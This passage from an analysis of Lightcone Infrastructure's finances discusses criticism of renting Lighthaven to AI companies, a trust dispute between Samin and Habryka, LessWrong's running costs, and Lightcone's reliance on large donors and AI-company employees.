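Samin's main complaint was about who could use Lighthaven. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had spoken there at a conference held by an outside group. Habryka had also written in 2024 that he would rent to teams from the leading AI companies at a fair price, "and maybe somewhat more as a tax". Many donors believe these companies are putting everyone's lives at risk. Samin said some of his friends regretted their gifts when they learned of the policy, because they thought they had paid for a place that helps humanity survive rather than a venue anyone could hire.

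Habryka rejected that description of Lighthaven. He said that he looked for clients whose work he thought valuable and charged potentially enormous premiums to those whose work he thought harmful. He said he would probably give Google DeepMind's safety team a discount, charge Anthropic's safety team a little extra, and charge far more to an OpenAI team that was making its systems more powerful. He would not turn a conference away for inviting Altman. He argued that LessWrong and Lighthaven both exist for discussion, and that banning people he disagreed with would pressure everyone around him to conform.

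A critic in the comments, apparently Samin, replied that "somewhat more" in 2024 had become "potentially enormous" in 2025. Habryka said that the policy had never changed and that the surcharge had always depended on the client. Both descriptions can be true, and he accepted that someone could reasonably have read the 2024 wording as promising only a modest surcharge. Early on, Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings* offered lower prices for projects Lightcone considered good for the world, and said that it would rent to many other people to cover its costs. But this gave donors little reason to expect AI companies among the clients, and they cannot check the size of a premium that Lightcone sets privately.

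The departure of MATS makes Samin's question more important, because an empty campus gives Lightcone a stronger reason to accept a client it dislikes. A company that pays well above the cost of its event does not use up donors' money, and may reduce how much Lightcone has to ask them for. But donations also keep the campus open for that company to rent, so someone who objects to helping AI companies at all would have reason not to give, however much the company pays.

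Samin also questioned whether Habryka could be trusted. He said that he had told Habryka about another group's plans so that the two could work together, and immediately afterwards had asked him to use the information only for that purpose. By his account, Habryka replied a week later that he had already told some people and had never agreed to any conditions. Samin didn't accuse the other group of wrongdoing, so he saw no reason for Habryka to pass the information on. Several readers pointed out that Samin had left out the details an outsider would need to judge this. One of them, who also would not recommend giving to Lightcone, still found his case unpersuasive.

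Finally, Samin argued that LessWrong could run on much less than Lightcone spends. Another critic estimated the necessary cost at a tenth or even a hundredth of $1.4 million a year. Habryka replied that no comparable site runs that cheaply, and repeated his warning that neglected forums decline. Moderation had also become harder. He said that new material had more than tripled in 2025 and that much of it was AI-written text that broke the site's rules, though new tools had cut the time needed to process it by about 40 per cent.

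A hundredth of the present cost would be $14,000, which would not pay for one part-time moderator. But some of the spending on software is clearly optional. In 2025 Lightcone spent about eight months of staff time, or roughly $155,000 at its average cost per core employee, rebuilding LessWrong's code. This made the site faster and its code easier for AI coding tools to handle, but Habryka said the decision was controversial among his staff.

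### Many donors or a few large ones

After Good Ventures left, Lightcone had good reason to want many donors. Roughly 600 people gave to the 2024 appeal, and none of them could have forced Lightcone to close by no longer giving. But the average gift was more than $3,000, and when a reader complained that the reference to bitcoin seemed to be aimed at the wealthy, Habryka admitted that Lightcone relies largely on substantial private donations.

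Losing one large donor can therefore cost Lightcone as much as losing dozens of average ones. One person who had given $100,000 the year before, about as much as 30 average donors combined, gave nothing to the 2026 appeal. This donor still valued LessWrong but disliked campaigns to influence public opinion, had little enthusiasm for the Democratic Party or most conferences, and would have preferred the staff to work on their own research and ideas. A married couple gave $100,000 to the same appeal, about twice their previous gift, and said the increase was mostly because less of their wealth was tied up in private companies.

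When a reader asked whether to give now or wait a year, Habryka put Lightcone's discount rate at 15 to 20 per cent, so $1,000 today is worth about as much to it as $1,150 to $1,200 next year. He had also learned not to expect people to give more when their investments grew. Regular monthly gifts would make planning easier, and one donor recommended them to others, but Lightcone still has to raise most of its budget from scratch each winter.

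Lightcone also spends a lot of effort raising money from individual donors. The 2026 appeal ran to more than 13,000 words, and a regular donor said that this much detail made no difference to his gifts. Lightcone again offered T-shirts and plaques, and donors abroad still needed separate arrangements to get tax relief. Habryka thought an easier route for small British donors would take him over 40 hours to set up, and recalled that a German partner had stopped handling gifts to Lightcone because there were too few to justify the work. A single foundation grant of $2 million would avoid most of this work, but if the foundation later withdrew, Lightcone would be in the same position as in 2024.

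Staff at AI companies may become an important source of money. In December 2025 Habryka put the chance that Anthropic would go public in 2026 at about 35 per cent. He thought its employees might want to give away over $5 billion a year by the end of 2026, though he expected only about half of that money to be donated.

He does not want Lightcone to depend on AI companies' employees. He first said that he would not let them provide more than half of its funding, then lowered his guess to 40 per cent. On a $2 million budget, that is $800,000, which one rich employee could give. He would not count gifts from DeepMind's safety staff toward the limit, because he considers them more independent of their employer's financial interests.

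One reader argued that twenty employees with differing views would be much safer donors than one foundation, since they were unlikely to withdraw together. Habryka agreed, but thought that people in the same social circle tend to change their minds together, so Lightcone might feel pressure not to offend them. He said he intensely regretted having relied so much on Open Philanthropy.

Habryka's comments establish the limit, but Lightcone does not seem to have published the share of its donations that comes from AI companies' staff, so it is unclear how close Lightcone is to that limit. He encouraged donors to use their employers' matching programmes and gave Google, DeepMind's parent company, as an example. Google matches up to $10,000 per employee, so some of Lightcone's money may come directly from an AI company.

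The limit also doesn't reduce Lightcone's dependence on Tallinn. In 2025 Lightcone paid his company $2 million in interest, including the deferred payment, while his award to Lightcone through the SFF that year was about $330,000 in cash before any match. Individual donors have largely replaced him in funding Lightcone's running costs, but he can still decide whether Lightcone gets more time when an interest payment is late.
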